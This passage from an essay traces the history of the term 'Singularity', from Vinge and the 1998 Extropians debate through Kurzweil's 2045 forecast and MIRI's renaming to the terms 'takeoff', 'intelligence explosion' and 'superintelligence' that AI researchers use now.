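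Each was describing a familiar kind of name. Someone who names their own theory has some authority over what the name means and could in principle withdraw or replace it, but someone who names a thing in the world has no special standing. An astronomer who discovers a comet may be wrong about its size, composition and orbit, and other astronomers will correct the errors and keep the name.

Yudkowsky's view is hard to apply to the Singularity because, unlike a comet, it could not be observed. People can use a name confidently even when it refers to nothing. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, and astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it did not exist. In 1998 nobody could point to the Singularity and settle whether Vinge, Yudkowsky and the FAQ were describing the same event. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed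 this problem himself. A week later he posted a parody of the debate in biblical language, in which "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". A mathematician saw models break down, a nanotechnologist saw complete control over matter, and an economist saw one more revolution that would proceed at a knowable pace.

Yudkowsky was right, though, about how people used the word. Some used it without asking what Vinge had in mind. Damien Sullivan argued that companies were already superhuman minds, since no single person understands a Boeing 747, and so the Singularity had happened or was under way. Vinge recalled someone in his audience in 1982 who thought a version of it had happened centuries ago.

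On 7 September, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Vinge then restated his two points and added that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. On 16 September, Hanson conceded with the words "O.K. Uncle". By "singularity", he wrote, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic views about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but Hanson did not consider them part of the concept and did not think Vinge was willing to defend them.

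This left nobody to carry out McCluskey's proposal. Vinge had admitted that the word was flawed, but people who thought they were discussing a real event had no reason to wait for his permission or follow his example. They also disagreed about which event it was, and every replacement described one version of it better than the others. "Singularity" described none of them very well, so people on all sides could keep using it, and they needed a common word to find one another's messages. Most of the subject lines in the debate begin with "Singularity", including those on messages from people who disliked the word.

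Even Moravec, who had told Vinge in 1982 that he would not have called it a singularity, used the term in the title of a paper, "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity", which Sandberg's Transhuman Page links to. By including "Vinge's" in the title, Moravec partly distanced himself from the term, but most later writers left out Vinge's name.

"The Spike" had a whole book behind it and did a little better than the names from the discussion. When a newspaper explained the Singularity in February 2000, a message to the Extropians' list presented the article alongside passages from *The Spike*, which was apparently hard to find in Britain. Two years later Broderick judged that his "shot seems to have fallen short". The name had made a small impact, mostly in Australia, and he expected a book by Ray Kurzweil to "crush my neologism in one fat blow". SF Encyclopedia now mentions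 *The Spike* in its entry on the Singularity.

Broderick proposed "the Spike" again in September 2004, in a comment on a blog post called *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. Another reader had just suggested a comparison with melting ice, in which the old rules stop applying and new ones take over. Vinge had explained his own image in much the same way six years earlier. Broderick considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall" but rejected both because they did not convey acceleration. "I don't know, heck, it's so hard," he wrote. "How about... the Spike?"

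Goertzel (2004), *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, an AI researcher's essay on managing the change, uses "Transcension" as the name of the event, though one of its section headings is "Singularity Stewardship". McCluskey's own suggestion was less successful. When More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the 1998 discussion in an anthology, as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, they kept eight of the thirteen commentators and left McCluskey out.

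More, who had expected a Surge, still writes about the subject. In 2025 he began a series of essays on his website, *Extropic Thoughts*. One of them, "The Non-Singular Singularity", distinguishes between accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, according to a passage that a reader quotes.

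## Kurzweil's book and the organisations that took the name, 1999 to 2013

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the book that Broderick expected to crush "the Spike", came out in 2005, later than planned. Kurzweil was an American inventor known for reading machines for the blind, flatbed scanners and speech recognition. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a profile published that November, gave 2002 as the book's publication year. In June 2002, Kurzweil told an online audience to expect it early in 2003.

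### From a law to a title

Kurzweil came to the subject through business. He thought most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to model how fast technologies improve. He set out the resulting "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produces the tools for the next, so progress is exponential. Any one technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but another takes over. Relays replaced electromechanical calculators, and vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed. By Kurzweil's figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Solomonoff had considered a similar succession in 1985 and said that expecting it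 to continue indefinitely took faith.

The essay was titled "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis" when J. R. Molloy copied it to the Extropians' list on 24 February 2001, in case it disappeared from the web. Kurzweil later renamed the essay after the law and kept "The Singularity is Near" for the book. He also used that title for his keynote of 15 June 2001 at Extro-5, the Extropy Institute's conference in San Jose. *Ray Kurzweil to Participate In Extro-5!!* (Russell, 2001) had announced a videoconference with 40 minutes on the forthcoming book and a long question session.

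Kurzweil was still getting used to the word when he gave a talk for the website Edge in 2001 or 2002. He says of the coming era, "I call it 'the Singularity'", but later attributes the term to "some people".

### Kurzweil's definition and Vinge's

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He thus defines it by Verticality, which Vinge considered only a plausible side effect. Kurzweil expects growth to look "essentially vertical" to people who have not enhanced themselves, but he says its rate will stay finite.

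Kurzweil also predicts superintelligence in the book, but well before the Singularity. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince a judge that it is human, by 2029. He thought it would then soar past human intelligence, because machines can copy what they know to one another. "But that's not the Singularity," he said in an online conversation with Vinge, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). By Vinge's definition it would be, so if Kurzweil's forecasts all came true, Vinge's Singularity would happen around 2029, near the end of the period Vinge had given in 1993, and Kurzweil's about sixteen years later.

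They also differed on who would be superintelligent. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, partly through billions of tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain. Vinge had listed such a merger as one of four routes to superintelligence, and thought the human era would end in any case. Kurzweil thought the machines themselves "will be human, even if they are not biological". He preferred "post biological" to "post human" because he thought "post human" suggested a loss.

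Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed most about Unpredictability, though politely. Kurzweil writes that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon. His book predicts that people will choose new bodies in virtual reality and that intelligence will eventually spread through all the matter in the universe. Machines will look after anyone who declines enhancement, as "transcendent servants". Vinge called this one of the more plausible scenarios, and a relatively happy one, but he was not convinced that any particular scenario was the most likely. He also thought the right comparison was between people and animals, or something more primitive still. Kurzweil agreed, saying, "By definition, we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own." That is hard to reconcile with how much of the book he spends describing the results of such processes.

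Kurzweil, like the Foresight Institute in 2000, adopted Vinge's term but rejected Vinge's reason for it. Max More had also accepted the term. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he listed three kinds of Singularity, the third being the surge he had predicted in 1998. Kurzweil replied that he also saw the Singularity as a surge.

### Why the curve gives no date

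Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days on a lake. The lake's owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and decides it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, the lily pads cover the whole lake and the fish have died.

The size of the lake sets the date of this disaster. If the lake were twice as big, the disaster would come one doubling later. As with Felten's bank account, no point on the curve itself is special. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable. But the knee, like the bend in Broderick's spike, moves when the scale of the graph changes.

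Kurzweil believed that computing follows a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This doesn't supply a date either. The 2001 essay gives a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y:

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 49 months |
| 1950 | about 1 | 27 months |
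| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The doubling time shrinks slowly throughout, and nothing special happens in 2045. (The essay also derives a formula from first principles, but as printed it simplifies to growth like e^(t²), which is not a double exponential. His assumptions do lead to one if the integration is done correctly. Neither formula ever reaches infinity.)

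Moravec had offered him an equation with a real singularity in it. Kurzweil's model assumes that the power of computers, V, is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build them, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. In an email of 15 February 1999, Moravec objected that independent improvements multiply. If one discovery halves the work and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, the two together give a fourfold gain. Power should then grow exponentially with knowledge:

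V = e^W and dW/dt = V, which give V = 1/(T − t)

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at time T. Kurzweil himself found another case in which growth becomes infinite. If spending on computers also rises in proportion to knowledge (W), total computing power grows as W², and the solution is of the same type as Solomonoff's.

The two agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. Moravec noted that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. Kurzweil found an infinite result hard to imagine and assumed that the true formulas "stop just short" of it. Moravec's version would not have produced a usable date anyway, because T depends on constants that nobody had measured.

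### A billion times humanity

The curve did not give Kurzweil a date for the Singularity, so he needed a threshold. In the book, he puts the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. He also expects the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000. The computers built in one year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of the human race, and for that reason he sets the date at 2045.

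By the same calculation, the computers built in a single year in the early 2030s would match humanity. Kurzweil says this will not be the Singularity because it is not yet a "profound expansion of our intelligence".

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and asks why the events of the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. It accepts that the billionfold figure might make sense as an upper bound, since something disruptive should have happened by then. It also notes that the calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil argues separately that software will come from studying the brain, but he does not show in years that it will arrive on time.

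The choice of threshold has only a modest effect on the date. At a doubling every eight or nine months, a thousandfold increase takes a little over seven years, so a threshold of a million would have moved the date only from 2045 to about 2038. Large errors in the estimate of the brain's capacity would also hardly change the date. The forecast is therefore robust if the trend continues, but this gives no reason to call one point on the trend the Singularity. Kurzweil may also have chosen the date before the threshold. He was already saying "around 2045" in February 2002, when by his formula $1,000 would not buy the capacity of humanity until 2049.

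### Yudkowsky's objection

During the 2002 chat, Yudkowsky asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 if the Singularity would not begin until about 2040. Kurzweil answered that the new minds would need time to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. A few days later, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that Kurzweil used the word to mean "the ordinary progress of technology". He wrote that in Kurzweil's world, industry produces superhuman minds as it produces everything else, then continues at the pace already projected. Yudkowsky recalled asking Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil had replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue.

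The reply has some basis, since Hanson had argued in 1998 that chips become harder to design as they improve, but it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own figures. He writes that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. He also expects the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. Those scientists would make that much progress in 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

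Yudkowsky concluded that he could not "ethically help spread" Kurzweil's model. But he saw one benefit in the shared name, since people who had learned of the "pseudo-Singularity" from Kurzweil might search the web for the word and find the Singularity Institute.

### An institute, a conference and a university

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Leo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the founding date as 27 July 2000, two months after the Foresight Institute's "Confronting Singularity" weekend. The Singularity Institute's subject was the singularity as Vinge described it, and how to make it turn out well.

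Four years after refusing to help spread Kurzweil's model, Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit with him. Wikipedia's *Singularity Summit* lists both men and the investor Peter Thiel as founders. The Summit first met at Stanford University in 2006, then every year until 2012 in San Francisco, San Jose or New York. By the end, the Institute claimed about 1,000 attendees, in a notice circulated by the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. Speakers included Hanson, Sandberg and Benford, who had all contributed to the 1998 discussion.

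Singularity University was closer to Kurzweil's idea. He founded it in September 2008 with Peter Diamandis, chairman of the X Prize Foundation, and several others, at a meeting hosted by NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The press release announcing it in February 2009 seemed to count NASA staff among the founders, and NASA (2009) had to add a clarification. The university taught leaders and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies and said it offered tools for solving "humanity's greatest challenges", an aim that does not depend on superhuman minds.

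In November 2012 the university acquired Singularity Hub, a technology news site. On 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had also bought the Summit. *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the sale included the rights to the name "Singularity Institute". The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the sale as part of a move away from movement-building after twelve years. The institute put most of the money into a fund for a "Friendly AI team".

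The Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. It had agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit, "to avoid brand confusion" with the university (MIRI, 2013). MIRI acknowledged that some supporters might complain that the new name didn't describe its work clearly, but its market research suggested that this was an advantage. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's work can change. MIRI added that the name was easy to spell and suited its shift towards technical research.

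The announcement contains no criticism of the word "Singularity" or of Kurzweil's use of it, so it does not show that the Institute gave up the word on principle. The remark about "partisan" names does suggest that the old name had not helped with recruiting. The Institute kept its mission, to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and so was still concerned with the event that Vinge had called the Singularity.

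### Whose meaning the public learned

The press described the Singularity in terms of Kurzweil's exponential curve and usually gave his date, 2045. The transhumanist magazine h+ presented it as an overall exponential trend in technology. Fortune predicted it "by 2045 or so", when technology would be moving too fast for "strictly biological" humans to comprehend. *TIME's report on our robotic future*, in The Week, defined it as the point at which the progress of machines overtakes that of humans, and attributed the date to Kurzweil.

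All three pieces are about Kurzweil or his forecasts, so they would be expected to define the word his way. Other sources are more mixed. *Thought Experiments* (2005), an interview with Kurzweil in Asimov's Science Fiction, still names Vinge as the genre's most articulate spokesman for the idea, but explains it through the price of microprocessors. A 2011 blog post about Kurzweil's talk at the first Summit credits Vinge with the term and Kurzweil with popularising it, and repeats Good's argument about superintelligent minds designing better ones. The science-fiction dictionary's main definition is nearer to Kurzweil's than to Vinge's, but it is also close to Stiegler's from 1989, so Kurzweil made an existing meaning famous and added a predicted date.

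Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that an exponential trend does not reach infinity at any date, but this qualification spread less widely. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the Singularity is named after a function that breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress. It then describes Kurzweil's law as an exponential trend, which never goes to infinity in this way.

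## The terms AI researchers use instead

Many of the people who studied advanced AI most closely were giving up the word "singularity" while newspapers repeated Kurzweil's date. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, the term is "no longer in much use" among people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is an opinion from inside the field, and the site gives no count to support it. Depending on what they mean, they now say "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement", "takeoff" or "superintelligence".

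### Wrong for some, meaningless to others

In September 2004, the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton wrote in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* that the term was wrong for people who know its mathematical meaning and "meaningless to those who don't". Broderick had already made the second objection when he proposed "the Spike".

Templeton's example was the origin of language. Human ancestors who could not speak would never have understood the beauty of a poem, however long someone explained it, so language was a singularity in Vinge's sense. But nobody could name the exact moment when a language capable of Shakespeare arose. The change was continuous, unlike the function 1/x, which has a gap at zero.

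Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that Templeton was assuming a slow change. In what Atkins called a "hard takeoff", a rapidly self-improving machine might transform the world in days, and people could later point to "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". He thought the word "singularity" would then come very close to its mathematical roots. But a minute-by-minute graph of those 75.8 hours could be as smooth as Templeton's history of language. Atkins had shown only that the word suits a fast Singularity better than a slow one, which is a drawback because the name is used for both.

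A reader called Steve had a better defence. He thought people only needed a label that they could pronounce and that nobody had taken, and those who had never heard of 1/x could learn what the word meant. This answers half of Templeton's complaint, but the other half is harder to answer because people with mathematical training already have a meaning for the word and tend to argue with that one. Felten used the first post of his series to show that machine intelligence would not literally grow to infinity. One reader agreed, but said this was not the claim he had in mind, because he had understood the singularity as the point at which machines surpass people and can build better machines, "regardless of the rate of improvement".

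By March 2008 Templeton had proposed a replacement in *Better word than "singularity" - "The Takeoff"*. He complained that Kurzweil had greatly boosted the old term "against my advice". He argued that nobody would take the new name literally, because everyone knows what an aircraft does when it takes off, and that it suggests both a sudden acceleration and a departure into a new realm. People who studied the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. One reader found the word too bland, and Templeton admitted that it might not be strong enough. He briefly considered "The Upheave", which had the advantage of not being a real word but suggested vomiting.

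### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky thought people were using one word for three different arguments, a complaint that would have applied to any single name, including Templeton's. In a September 2007 post on the Singularity Institute's blog, he called the arguments the "three major schools" and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
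|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. |
| Event Horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent. The future after such minds exist is therefore absolutely unpredictable. |
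| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can make minds more intelligent than any human, those minds can improve intelligence further, which closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Minds far more powerful than human ones appear before the process reaches physical limits. |

Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil, John Smart and, less certainly, the futurist Alvin Toffler as advocates of Accelerating Change. Vinge was the only advocate he listed for the Event Horizon. He named himself and Good as advocates of the Intelligence Explosion.

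Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend today's version of Moore's Law to 2099, well past the arrival of superhuman AI. On the Event Horizon view, nobody can make such a forecast, while on the Intelligence Explosion view, the forecast is too slow because the new minds would be designing the chips. He had accused Kurzweil of much the same mistake in 2002.

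The other two schools conflict less. Yudkowsky illustrated the Event Horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play at its level to predict its moves, but a beginner playing against it could predict with great confidence that it would win. The Intelligence Explosion needs only predictions of this second kind, about how capable the machines become. It contradicts the claim that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", but it fits well with the milder view Vinge took in 1998.

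Yudkowsky disliked seeing the three schools mashed into "Singularity paste". He also refused to count the Extropian FAQ's version, the moment of fastest progress, as a school, because nothing followed from that definition. Bostrom's three claims of 1998 could all be true, so someone who said "I believe in the Singularity" might mean all of them. But nobody can consistently hold all three of Yudkowsky's strong claims, so two people who both said they believed in the Singularity might each think the other badly wrong.

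He wrote that the Event Horizon was the original meaning of the word. By his own account, then, his school had a weaker claim to "Singularity" than Vinge's, and it already had its own name from Good. LessWrong's entry on the Singularity now repeats the three schools and refers readers to separate entries on the intelligence explosion, the event horizon thesis, and hard and soft takeoff.

### Bostrom gives up the word

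In 1998 Bostrom wanted Vinge to say which claim defined "singularity". He stopped using the term in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), where he wrote that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He considered most of these meanings and connotations irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms.

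The associations of "singularity" with immortality and the Rapture were a particular problem for Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that an intelligence explosion would end in disaster. When he quoted Good's famous sentence, he included the condition about keeping the machine under control.

Bostrom also wanted to keep his case separate from arguments about growth curves. Hanson had estimated from historical data that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom described this pattern in his first chapter but put little weight on it. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, and a reader who rejected the extrapolation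 could still accept that machines might become much more intelligent than people. If Bostrom had called his subject "the singularity", many readers would have expected him to defend the extrapolation.

Like Bostrom, a blogger gave up the word "singularity" because of what other people had attached to it, in *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023). Bostrom wanted to discuss the machines without the acceleration, while the blogger wanted a word for the acceleration alone. In the blogger's account, "singularity" had been a useful term for technology that improves technology in shorter and shorter cycles, until even the near future is unpredictable. After 2000 it came to mean uploaded minds living in pleasant simulations, and the "Rapture" meaning took over. The blogger had tried "Whitewater world" as a substitute, did not think much of it, and asked readers for something better.

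### The academics who kept it

Other academics thought they could solve the problem by defining the word first. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the "core" sense, which he used throughout, each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, as Good had described. This process need not be fast or reach infinity.

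Chalmers then defined three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued as follows:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
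4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thought the later steps could well take only years, but his argument would succeed even if they took decades. His singularity therefore requires Superintelligence but very little Verticality, though most people associate "singularity" with suddenness.

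Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which computers design faster computers, shortening each round of design. Solomonoff had made this argument in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers combined them in an example in which machines take two years, by their own clock, to produce successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. As in Yudkowsky's version, infinitely many rounds fit into four years by an ordinary clock, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. He wrote that this would "truly deserve" the name "singularity", though the laws of physics would stop it first.

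Nearly all the improvement in this example is in speed. After five rounds, which take 3.875 years, the machines are 32 times as fast but only 61% more intelligent. They do not become a hundred times as intelligent until less than a microsecond before the end of the fourth year. If physics stopped the process before that last microsecond, the machines would be very fast, but their intelligence would have risen much less.

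In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used "singularity" in its strict sense, an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time, and "explosion" for a rapid but finite increase. He thought physics would probably prevent a true singularity, but if people or machines turned the whole planet into the best computers that physics allows, he would count that as a reasonable approximation.

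Even an infinity may depend on how somebody chooses to measure intelligence. Hutter imagined a world that consists entirely of chess, where a program that plays perfectly scores 1 and nothing can score higher. Suppose the best program scores t at time t, so that it scores 0.9 at time 0.9 and approaches perfection at time 1. Nothing explodes. Now replace each score I with 1/(1 − I):

| Time | Original score | New score |
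|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The programs, their games and their ranking are the same in both columns, but the new scale produces a singularity at time 1. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. Broderick's graph of record primes had the same problem.

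Hutter also asked who would notice an explosion. If a simulated world and everyone in it kept speeding up, the inhabitants would feel no change, except that the universe outside would seem to slow down. People outside could follow for a while by recording events and replaying them slowly, but in the end they might see only noise. An enormous speed explosion could therefore happen without anyone inside or outside perceiving an intelligence explosion.

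The volume *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) covers more than one hypothesis, as its title suggests. Its editors distinguished a singularity of artificial superintelligence, in which software improves itself, from a posthuman one, in which people enhance themselves, and gave them different parts of the book. The first contribution after the editors' overview, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", uses a different term in its title. Thorstad later took his definition from the editors in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which treats the hypothesis as having three components. He probably had to use the word "singularity" because readers know the hypothesis by that name.

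These definitions work well within each text, but they don't agree with one another. Hutter defines the singularity as an infinity, which Chalmers's definition doesn't require. Chalmers's definition also makes the word redundant. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on his paper, he begins a definition with "A singularity (or an intelligence explosion)", and "intelligence explosion" could replace "singularity" throughout his argument without losing anything. Hutter has a better reason to keep "singularity" because he needs a word for the infinite case, though he thought that case would probably never occur.

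Treating "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as synonyms can also confuse the history. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), people have quoted von Neumann as calling "this intelligence explosion a singularity". The review is referring to Ulam's 1958 sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines.

### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" grew out of a narrower argument about how long the change would take. In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen summarised the two sides for the Extropians' list. In a "spike", one person or a very small group working with a computer would find a way to amplify their own intelligence, use that gain to find the next, and so on. The transition would take days or weeks and produce a single superintelligence. In a "swell", each advance would need a laboratory full of specialists, a large part of society would take part, and the transition might last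 a decade.

Clemmensen admitted that the historical evidence supported the swell, since movable type and the computer had both amplified human intelligence without setting off a spike. Believers in the spike replied that history could not settle the matter, because a spike can happen only once. This is true, but it also means that no number of technologies failing to set off a spike would count as evidence against their view.

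Broderick protested that this was not what he had meant by "spike", and Sandberg answered that prediction horizons were irrelevant to the discussion so far: "only speed and bootstrapping is". ("Bootstrapping" means using each improvement to make the next.) People on the Extropians' own list were discussing the arrival of superhuman minds and needed terms for fast and slow versions of it, but they did not need Unpredictability, the claim from which Vinge had taken the word "singularity".

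By September they had several terms. Yudkowsky contrasted a "Strong Singularity" with a "Soft" one, and in another message wrote that enhancing human brains would have "a relatively long takeoff time". On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge divided the possibilities into three: no recognisable singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. Vinge had already used "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" in his replies to the thirteen commentators, which, by Hanson's account, came before the open discussion began on 6 September. These are among the earliest known uses of the terms. Vinge did not explain either one, perhaps because he expected readers of the list to know them or thought their meaning obvious.

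He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, starting in a network of many small computers. The next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complicated software. He thought a gentle takeoff, in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into one large organism, was the least likely of the three.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge defined a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, and said people might still argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff lasts "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious warning. Vinge classed Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts as soft takeoffs and found reasons to be hopeful about them. He thought a hard takeoff would be more like an earthquake or an avalanche, and might well be impossible to plan for. He suggested that one might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment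 or at the climax of an arms race.

"Foom" is a more colourful word for a hard takeoff and imitates the sound of something suddenly expanding. Yudkowsky used it in his 2007 post, and he and Hanson debated the idea at length in 2008. The collected text, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, includes "AI Go Foom" and "Emulations Go Foom", both by Hanson, the sceptic. According to AISafety.info, both men eventually expected very fast change. Yudkowsky thought it would be sudden and start in one place, when a single system began to improve itself, while Hanson expected a more gradual process spread across many systems.

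In 2014, Bostrom divided takeoffs into three speeds. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on his book, gives decades or centuries for a slow takeoff and months or years for a moderate one, while a fast one could be over in minutes. He also used the term "crossover" for the point after which most further improvement comes from the system itself. Vinge would call a two-year transition soft, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Paul Christiano uses "slow takeoff" for a transition that eventually turns into hyperbolic growth, which most people would not call slow.

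"Takeoff" is also confusing, but people who disagree about whether a takeoff is slow can ask each other how many months they have in mind. Disagreements about "singularity" are much harder to clarify this way. Templeton wanted "takeoff" to name the whole event, but researchers use it only for the transition.

### Explosion, loop and system

"Intelligence explosion" names a process, and Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy gives it a fairly exact meaning. Suppose each improvement triggers k further improvements of about the same size. If k is 0.5, the process stops after a total of two improvements, including the first. If k is 0.9, it stops after ten. If k is 1.01, it does not stop by itself, and the thousandth round contains about 21,000 improvements. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic for neutrons, and a reaction becomes self-sustaining when k reaches 1.

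This calculation doesn't include how long each round takes. A thousand rounds would take less than three years if each took a day, but a thousand years if each took a year. The value of k determines whether there is an explosion, and the length of the rounds determines how fast the takeoff is. Christiano can therefore expect a slow takeoff and, as AISafety.info reports, still think an intelligence explosion "very likely".

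*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes "recursive self-improvement" as a loop in which an AI system upgrades itself and so gets better at finding more upgrades. An intelligence explosion may follow if the pace keeps increasing, but the loop can also run without one, as it does when k is 0.5. In September 1998 Hanson was already quoting Yudkowsky on "seed AI", a machine meant to start such a loop. Yudkowsky expected it to progress through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He has since come to think that ordinary improvements made by people may produce jumps in ability large enough for a hard takeoff before any machine needs to improve itself.

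More recent writers have classified intelligence explosions by what has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* starts with three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. In a "software" explosion, better software is enough to keep progress accelerating. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs better chip production as well. Solomonoff used one variable for all of this, the computing power that a dollar buys.

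Researchers have also begun to use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked AI researchers about an argument it calls the "intelligence explosion". In the argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast. The median answer was that the argument had a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct, which has hardly changed since 2016. But the wording given to the researchers did not include the phrase or mention any mind more intelligent than a human. AI systems no more intelligent than human researchers would satisfy it if there were enough of them. The argument therefore mostly describes Verticality, and the meaning of "Singularity" changed in the same way when Stiegler explained it in 1989.

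"Superintelligence" names a kind of system, regardless of how it was built or how long that took. In the 1998 debates the Extropians used the word so often that they shortened it to "SI". Clemmensen ended his message about spikes and swells with "You can be in my SI if I can be in yours." The word doesn't specify how much more intelligent than people the system must be. Chalmers reserved it for AI++, which exceeds people by about as much as people exceed mice. Two years later Hutter adopted Chalmers's levels but applied "super-intelligence" to AI+, which includes machines only slightly more intelligent than the best human, and called anything incomprehensibly beyond people "hyper-intelligent".

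### "The Gentle Singularity"

The older word, "singularity", is still useful for a title. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity", and Clark (2025) posted its opening to an email list. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman writes that humanity is close to building "digital superintelligence", and that so far this is "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

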